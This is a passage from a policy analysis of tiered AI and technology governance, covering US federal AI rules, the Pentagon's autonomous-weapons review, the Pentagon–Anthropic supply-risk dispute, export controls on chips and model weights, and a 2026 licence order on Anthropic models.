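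Supporters of the Act can reply that most everyday harm from AI depends on how it is used. An unfair ranking matters when someone loses out on a job because of it, and a regulator can check a hiring tool for bias much more easily than it can check a chatbot for every possible misuse. Applying the high-risk rules to every model that could rank applicants would burden thousands of harmless products. Legislators recognised that regulating by use was incomplete when they added the chapter on models, and under the Commission's draft guidelines, companies cannot escape Annex III by dividing a task among several agents.

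The defence is convincing for tools sold for a particular purpose, like the applicant ranker. It is weaker for the employer with the chatbot, because the Act puts the heaviest duties on the party least able to carry them out. The rules on powerful models do not solve that problem, because they concern large-scale harm, which would not include 50 people being wrongly rejected for a job.

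## United States government rules for its own use of AI

The US government has separate rules for its own use of AI in civilian work, national security systems and weapons. These rules specify more exactly than most company policies which official decides a doubtful case and what that official must put in writing. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over whether a supplier can add its own limits.

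### The high-impact category for civilian agencies

Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, sets the rules for the government's civilian use of AI. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. According to ML Strategies (2025), a government relations firm, the memorandum replaced the previous administration's multi-tiered system with a single category, "high-impact" AI.

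AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on interests such as civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services. It is still high-impact if a human reviews the output.

OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, limiting the reach of protected speech, and hiring or dismissing federal employees. The list is not exhaustive, so agencies must also apply the definition of high-impact to uses not on it.

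For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment
- assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it and a signature from the official who accepts the risk
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
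- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. High-impact uses therefore belong in the restricted tier. M-25-21 does not list banned uses, but an agency must stop using a system if it cannot properly reduce the system's risks.

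### Who can grant an exception

Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that scores claims for likely fraud. Detecting benefit fraud is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. If a high score is the main reason the agency stops a payment, the use is high-impact even if a clerk confirms each decision. If staff use the score only to choose which files to read first, an official might conclude that the score is not a principal basis for any decision.

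That official must send the reasoning in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can reverse the conclusion at any time. The argument has a weakness, because a clerk who opens a file expecting fraud may be more likely to find it. The EU AI Act would not allow a similar exemption for a listed system that profiles people, but Vought sets no such limit.

If the agency accepts that the tool is high-impact, it can still ask for a waiver. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant one, in coordination with other officials, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. The officer must find in writing that meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Each waiver covers a specific application. The officer must report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.

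Only the Chief AI Officer can waive any of the seven requirements, so a waiver belongs in the escalation-required tier. But a less senior official can decide that a listed use is not high-impact, which removes all seven at once. An agency under pressure would find that easier than seeking a waiver. Agencies must generally publish a summary of every such decision and every waiver, which gives outsiders some chance to notice misuse.

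Small, temporary pilots are also exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. The officer has a conflict of interest, because the job includes both promoting and policing AI in the agency. The post already existed under President Biden, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted at least 57 agencies that had filled it by July 2024.

### The national security framework of 2024

M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems, and its minimum practices do not bind the intelligence agencies. The Biden administration wrote separate rules for national security in October 2024. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

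- profile or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion
- infer people's emotions, without a lawful and justified reason
- infer characteristics such as religion or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack, without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
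- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- publish intelligence reports based solely on AI without an adequate warning
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons

Several of these bans added little to existing law because they covered only "unlawful" conduct. Others allowed a use under certain conditions. For example, an agency could use AI to estimate casualties if it tested the system and had trained staff oversee the estimates.

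The framework also presumed seven kinds of activity to be high-impact, including classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and deploying malware that could spread by itself. It treated AI that significantly influenced an immigration decision as high-impact and prohibited AI from making the final decision. Some risky uses also needed approval from an agency's senior leaders.

Chief AI Officers could waive the minimum practices, but not the bans, for up to a year at a time. They had to consult civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, and report each waiver to agency leaders immediately and to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. Breaking Defense (2024) concluded that the policy mainly regulated sensitive uses rather than banning them.

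### What replaced it in June 2026

The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the Biden administration wrote the framework to carry out Biden's memorandum.

Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new governance policy and a classified annex. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The new policy is supposed to follow civilian rules such as M-25-21 where appropriate, so national security agencies may end up with a high-impact category but no list of bans.

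NSPM-11 has a much shorter list of prohibitions than the 2024 framework. It bars national security agencies from developing or using AI for censorship, ideological slant, or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It omits the earlier rules on nuclear decisions and casualty estimates, although the new policy, the annex or another rule could contain them.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster while keeping systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. EPIC, a privacy organisation, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious approach in NSPM-11 and that month's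 executive order on AI security. These readings are compatible because the administration wants more control over the technology but has removed specific limits on how its own agencies may use it.

### Which weapons need senior review

The 2024 framework left weapons to Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

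The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out, require a "human in the loop". They generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they are made available for operational use.

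The Pentagon exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or ships on operations, under the same two conditions
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

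The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones at all.

### A drone that hunts tanks

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that circles over a valley for an hour and destroys any enemy tank of a certain model. The drone would be autonomous because it would choose its own targets, and under the directive a model of tank is not a "specific target group". If an operator had picked out a particular formation of tanks, the drone would be semi-autonomous and exempt. Since it is autonomous and is an offensive weapon that uses explosives, none of the exemptions applies.

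The Army must therefore submit the drone for both reviews:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must approve** | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| **Human judgment** | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | The Army has demonstrated that the drone, its controls and the training allow this |
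| **Limits on attacks** | The drone keeps to the intended time and area, or stops or asks an operator | Covered by the checks on human judgment and performance |
| **Risk to others** | The design and planned use account for people and objects that are not targets | Covered by the legal review and performance tests |
| **Failure and interference** | The design minimises both | Protections are in place, and the Army monitors for changes that could cause failures |
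| **Testing** | The Army has plans for realistic tests | Tests assess the drone under realistic conditions and show that the Army can reprogram it quickly |
| **Operators** | No separate finding | Training is adequate, and the controls are clear and include a way to switch functions off |
| **AI principles** | The Army has plans to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | Use of the drone will be consistent with them |
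| **Law** | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At the first review, the officials might ask what the drone does if the wind carries it out of the valley, or if a farmer parks a tractor beside a tank. At the second, they would want test results that cover decoys and jamming. The Army cannot proceed without their approval.

The reviewers would find it hardest to judge whether an operator who chooses the valley, the hour and the model of tank has enough control. The directive does not define "appropriate", so they could approve the drone even though nobody would confirm each attack.

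Approval also covers the weapon as a whole, so a trained crew could send the drone out many times without returning to the three officials. European police, by contrast, need authorisation for every use of live facial recognition. The Army would need two new reviews if it changed the drone substantially, for instance by adding supply trucks to its targets or adapting it for cities. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

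### How the Pentagon has applied the directive

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the directive began, that no weapon had yet required senior review. The armed services may not have proposed any weapons that needed it, or may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

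Human Rights Watch also considers the waiver a significant loophole. Legislative text collected by ETO, which tracks AI policy, would require the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days after granting any waiver and explain the reason.

In NSPM-11, Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update on time, so the procedure above may have changed. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, at a time when people disagree about what "autonomous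 weapons" means. The wording matters because a change to "specific target group" could exempt the tank-hunting drone from both reviews.

The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Officials were already working to short deadlines (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

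*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. This finding does not show that anyone skipped a senior review.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for national security customers but still contractually barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion.

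On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The decision also applied to contractors that had built Claude into the department's systems.

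The Pentagon and Anthropic put the same uses in different tiers. Under Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons are in the escalation-required tier, because the Pentagon may build them if senior officials approve. Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous killing, even if those officials approved it. The Pentagon's position on surveillance also allows anything the law permits, while Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance could exclude a lawful programme.

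### Who should set the prohibited tier?

The Pentagon mainly argues that it should keep control of its essential operations. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal blog, describes this as a right not to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with those operations. Elected leaders and military commanders, rather than private companies, are accountable for the use of force. If every supplier added its own bans, a commander could also face different rules for each piece of software.

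NSPM-11 made this position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

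The argument is strongest against a supplier that could switch off or alter a model during an operation. A written limit on use is less dangerous to troops because the Pentagon knows about it in advance and can buy another model for the banned tasks. But the two risks are hard to separate in practice, since a developer can train a model to refuse the uses its contract forbids.

A supplier also has good reasons to set limits. It may know more than its customer about how its model fails, and "any lawful use" provides little protection where the law does not yet address what AI makes possible. The executive branch can rewrite its own policies, as Trump did with the 2024 framework. Congress could set firmer limits by statute, and the Arms Control Association reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons.

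In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic objects that the government can now exclude any contractor without evidence of "hostility or bad motive", and argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). This argument is narrower than a claim that companies should decide military policy. Anthropic also warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

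This is Anthropic's better argument. The Pentagon can reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but calling the supplier a security risk also restricts its business with other contractors.

### The appeals ruling and the request for a rehearing

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Henderson dissented. The court did not have to decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

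On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Among other things, it argued that the decision conflicts with a ruling by a federal court in northern California on a parallel designation, as Bot Mutiny reports.

The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

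## Export control lists as a way of classifying technology

Governments sorted technology into tiers long before large AI models existed, mainly to decide what companies could export. The main American list of dual-use technology is the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. Where it can, BIS defines each item by measurable features, such as how fast a chip calculates.

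Whether a company may export an item depends on the item's place on the list, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. A company may therefore be free to sell a machine in one country and have almost no chance of getting permission to sell it in another.

### What a classification number contains

BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* divides the list into ten categories, such as electronics, computers and aerospace. Each category has the same five groups: equipment and components (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E), meaning technical knowledge such as blueprints. Every entry has a five-character code. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components.

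The last three digits indicate why BIS controls the item. Numbers from 000 to 099 stand for national security, 100 to 199 for missile technology, 200 to 299 for nuclear non-proliferation, and 300 to 399 for chemical and biological weapons. BIS may have several reasons but can show only one in the number, so exporters have to read the full entry. For example, 3A090 falls in the national security range, but BIS requires licences for these chips mainly for regional stability reasons.

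Each reason corresponds to one or more columns in the Country Chart, a table with a row for each country. An X where the row and column meet means the exporter needs a licence, unless an exception applies.

Items that fall under the export rules but match no entry belong to a residual class called EAR99. According to the encyclopaedia article *Commerce Control List*, these are generally low-technology consumer goods that need no licence unless they are going to an embargoed country or a worrying customer. BIS also has a temporary class for items it thinks it should control but has not yet permanently classified.

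Catch-all rules apply on top of the list and depend on the end use or end user, so they can cover even an EAR99 item. For example, an exporter needs a licence to sell an ordinary pump if it knows the buyer will use the pump to make chemical weapons. BIS also publishes an Entity List of organisations that need special treatment, and "red flags" that should make an exporter suspicious. It can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

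### One item, from classification to licence

BIS illustrates the process with a company that wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad. The item falls under an invented entry, 2A000. The 2 and the A mean equipment for processing materials, so the item could be a machine tool.

The company compares its machine with the technical descriptions in the entry and finds that it matches paragraph a. BIS controls the whole entry for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, but only paragraph b for nuclear non-proliferation, so the company can ignore the nuclear controls. In the Country Chart, Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but not in the anti-terrorism one. The company therefore needs a licence unless it can use an exception.

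The entry lists two licence exceptions. The one for low-value shipments has a limit of $5,000, so it does not cover the machine. The other, called GBS, covers certain goods that BIS controls only for national security, if they are going to a specified group of countries. If Chad is in the group and the company meets the other conditions, it can ship the machine without applying for a licence. BIS's example ends here, but a real exporter would also have to check the buyer. If the company learned that the machine would make parts for missiles, it could need a licence despite the exception.

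Goods that need neither a licence nor an exception are in the allowed tier. BIS announces in advance how it will judge applications for some goods that need a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", a company can still apply but should expect a refusal, so the policy is close to a prohibition.

Most exporters classify their own products, but those who are unsure can ask BIS for an official classification under the procedure in its *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*. The company submits technical specifications for up to six items, and recommends and justifies a classification for each. BIS replies with the entry and paragraph that apply, or with EAR99. A company can also ask for an advisory opinion on whether a particular deal needs a licence and would be likely to get one, but a favourable opinion does not oblige BIS to grant the licence.

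### How a control on spyware caught security research

Export controls are harder to word precisely for software than for machine tools. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common export lists, added controls aimed at commercial spyware. Companies had been selling governments tools for breaking into the phones and computers of journalists and dissidents.

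The members defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program would run instructions from outside. The members controlled products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

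Security researchers objected that this described their own work. Many exploits change a program's execution path so that it runs instructions from outside. Defenders write exploits to prove that flaws are real, and penetration testers use toolkits that generate and deliver them. A researcher who explained to a foreign software company how to exploit a flaw in its product could be exporting controlled technology. Giving the same explanation to a foreign colleague in the same office could also require a licence, because American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export".

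BIS made matters worse when it proposed an American version in May 2015. Companies would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and BIS planned to presume denial for products that included or supported zero-day exploits. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and did not adopt the proposal. The United States then asked the other Wassenaar members to change the original text.

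They did so in December 2017. The new text covers software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower category than software that operates or communicates with it. The members also exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) added changes from that meeting to the American list, but BIS did not add the intrusion software controls until October 2021.

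The 2021 rule created a licence exception for cybersecurity products. It allows exports to most destinations but excludes sanctioned countries and many government customers in countries of concern to the United States. A company also cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without the owner's authorisation.

The researchers were largely right about the 2013 text, since the governments later exempted much of the work the researchers had wanted to protect. The original definition described a technique that both attackers and defenders use, so describing it more exactly would not have separated the two groups. The American exception instead depends on who the customer is and whether the system's owner has given permission, much as Anthropic's verification scheme for security workers does.

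### Chips designed to fall below the limit

Chips are easier to define because engineers can measure their performance. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to develop advanced weapons and surveillance systems, including with AI.

BIS set two limits, and a chip had to reach both to fall under the new entry. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

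Nvidia's A100, a popular chip for training AI, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but was legal to sell because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, below one of the two limits.

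BIS (2023) closed this gap a year later. It rewrote the entry, partly to simplify the calculations, and extended the licence requirement to more countries. It dropped the data-exchange limit and kept the limit of 4,800 for what it now called total processing performance. It also added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have matched a large chip by combining several small ones that each fell below 4,800.

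Under the revised text, a data-centre chip falls into the stricter class if it scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A less strict class covers data-centre chips that score from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Companies could sell some chips in the less strict class to China after giving BIS 25 days' notice.

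Nvidia responded with another chip, the H20:

| Chip | Processing performance | Data exchange (GB per second) | October 2022 entry | October 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A100** | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| **A800** | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| **H20** | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

The H20's performance was just below 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was just below 3.2. The government still told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China.

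A company can legally design a product to fit the published limits, and exact limits make this easy. The limits still had an effect, since the H20 calculated at less than half the speed of the A100. But BIS was using its measurements as proxies for usefulness in AI, and Nvidia could reduce one of them without making the chip much less useful. BIS has changed its measurements before. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced a limit in millions of theoretical operations per second with one in weighted trillions of floating point operations, after the Wassenaar members agreed on a new formula.

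The government can also change what a classification means for a seller without moving the limit. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule that replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips sold to China with case-by-case review. The rule applies to Nvidia's H200, whose score of about 15,800 is more than three times the limit. Exporters must meet strict conditions, including independent testing in the United States and evidence that American customers have enough supply. The H200 stayed on the list, but selling it to China went from nearly prohibited to escalation-required.

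### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added AI models themselves to the list. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for model weights. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, a group that includes blueprints but not software. BIS (2025) noted that advanced AI increasingly lets laypeople write code or use scientific tools that once required specialised skills.

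Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the entry covered closed models, those with unpublished weights, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Models with published weights were exempt, however powerful they were.

BIS did not want to control closed models that were no better than ones anybody could download. It therefore used the most advanced published model as a baseline, judged by average score on widely used benchmarks. The entry did not apply to a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the baseline model, and a developer could ask BIS to confirm this. Any company could raise the baseline by publishing a stronger model, so a Chinese lab could have loosened US controls on American models.

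The rule mainly restricted where the weights could go. AGORA's copy of the text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), contains an exception for companies based in a list of favoured countries, provided they kept the weights in a secure facility outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also specifies that the conditions for approved data centres did not prohibit access to a model through an API, which lets customers send it requests. An American developer could therefore keep the weights at home and sell the model's answers abroad. This protected the developer from theft and copying, but it did little to stop a foreign customer from using the model for something dangerous.

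Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the congressional watchdog, found that the rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as if it no longer applied.

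The government struggled to agree on a replacement. A draft went to other agencies in late February 2026 and later disappeared from the official tracking system without explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. BIS deleted entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026, 22 months after creating it.

Because BIS never enforced the entry, nobody knows whether 10²⁶ was a good limit. Like the EU's figure, it could become outdated as training grows more efficient, as *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article on compute thresholds, also points out. The baseline in 4E091 would have made this worse in one respect, because it could exempt weaker closed models as published models improved but could not extend controls to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

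### From exporting chips to renting them

A Chinese company can use AI chips without owning them or bringing them into China. It can rent time over the internet on chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore.

The older rules also left doubt about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reported that after the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries abroad to acquire advanced Nvidia chips without licences. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that sellers had needed a licence all along if the customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The guidance did not address who could rent the chips.

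The rule of 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly the power of 760 H200 chips.

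Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 500 H200 chips to a Chinese AI company. The chips' combined score is about 7.9 million, below the threshold. If the operator rents the same customer another 300 chips at a second site, the total rises to about 12.7 million. BIS counts the two sites together if they are "linked", meaning they share resources and work as a unit. If they are separate, each appears to stay below the threshold. A customer could therefore divide its work among unconnected data centres, though training a large model would be somewhat less efficient.

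The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already provided this much power to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. BIS also added licence requirements for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared that buyers there would divert them. Shipments to qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

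*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. BIS had taken a small step in this direction in December 2024, when *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* clarified that a software key, which unlocks a program or machine, is controlled at the same level as whatever it unlocks.

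The new rule goes much further, although its legal basis is still the movement of a chip. A chip's legal position can change when someone else logs in, even if its classification number and location stay the same. This makes the rule harder to enforce than a limit on shipments, because customs officers can inspect a crate, but officials need the data centre's records to learn who is renting a chip. A customer may also hide behind a company registered elsewhere. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows about its customer's customers.

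### How the list compares with developers' catalogues

The Commerce Control List is clearly more open than AI developers' systems. Its text is public law, and a chipmaker can calculate in advance whether a new product will need a licence. AI developers publish their categories, but a user usually cannot tell beforehand whether a safety classifier will block a request. Both systems are less open about decisions on individual cases. BIS, for example, generally keeps licence applications confidential.

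BIS also asks the public for comments and publishes its answers. It received 43 comments on the October 2022 chip rule, covering 78 topics. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rule. BIS denied this but then simplified the text. OpenAI, by contrast, made its Critical cyber threshold easier to reach in 2025 without listing this among its key changes.

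However, BIS often asks for comments only after a rule takes effect. It argued in 2023 that a six-month delay to the first chip rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. That is a good reason to act quickly on chips, but asking first also has value. BIS published its spyware rule as a proposal, so security researchers could object before anyone had to obey it. The public can comment on the November 2026 rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. BIS acknowledged that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule, which is unusual. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

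If BIS refuses a company a licence, the company can appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau, generally within 45 days. It cannot use this appeal to challenge the rule itself, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review. Because the appeal stays within the agency, it is only a little more independent than Anthropic's process, in which rejected applicants appeal to Anthropic.

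The control list changes at widely varying speeds. The intrusion software controls took almost eight years to go from the first international text to an American rule. Part of that time was spent renegotiating the text with other governments, but BIS then took almost four years to adopt the revised version. It responded to the A800 within about a year. BIS can also suspend rules quickly, as it did when it put a rule on end users, published on 30 September 2025, on hold for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025). Anthropic changed its cybersecurity terms within three months, which helps when models improve quickly but gives users less time to adapt.

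The biggest difference is in the penalties. Someone who breaks a developer's usage policy can lose access to the model. A developer that departs from its own voluntary framework, as OpenAI probably did with Astra, mainly risks its reputation. Someone who wilfully breaks American export law can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties of more than $300,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and a convicted exporter may be unable to apply for licences for up to ten years.

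Penalties this heavy give companies a strong reason to classify their products carefully, but also to refuse lawful sales when they are unsure. Commenters on the 2022 chip rule warned BIS that smaller firms would "over-comply" in this way. The effect resembles the safety margin around Fable 5, except that Anthropic chose its margin and can measure how many harmless requests it blocks. BIS has no comparable count of the legal exports that companies forgo.

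## The June 2026 export licence order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department controlled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company without a public rule. The department usually controls a technology by publishing a rule, though it had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

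Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, and within hours the company switched off both models worldwide. It took 18 days for the government to withdraw the requirement completely:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **9 June** | Open to the public, with strong safeguards | Open to a small number of trusted partners |
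| **12 June** | Licence required for any foreign national; Anthropic cuts off everyone | The same |
| **26 June** | No change | No licence required for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own |
| **30 June** | Licence requirement withdrawn; public access returns the next day | Licence requirement withdrawn; Anthropic widens access in coordination with the government |

### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out everyone

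Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to a foreign national anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

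Under the export rules, someone on a student visa counts as a foreign national, but a permanent resident does not. If two Brazilian students in Boston both used Fable and only one had a green card, Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve the one without it, even though their accounts would have looked alike.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore had to disable both models for all customers. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

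Formally, the order put both models in the escalation-required tier, since Anthropic could apply for an "individually-validated license". That kind of licence suits a manufacturer shipping a machine to a known buyer. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, so the requirement worked as a ban for ordinary users.

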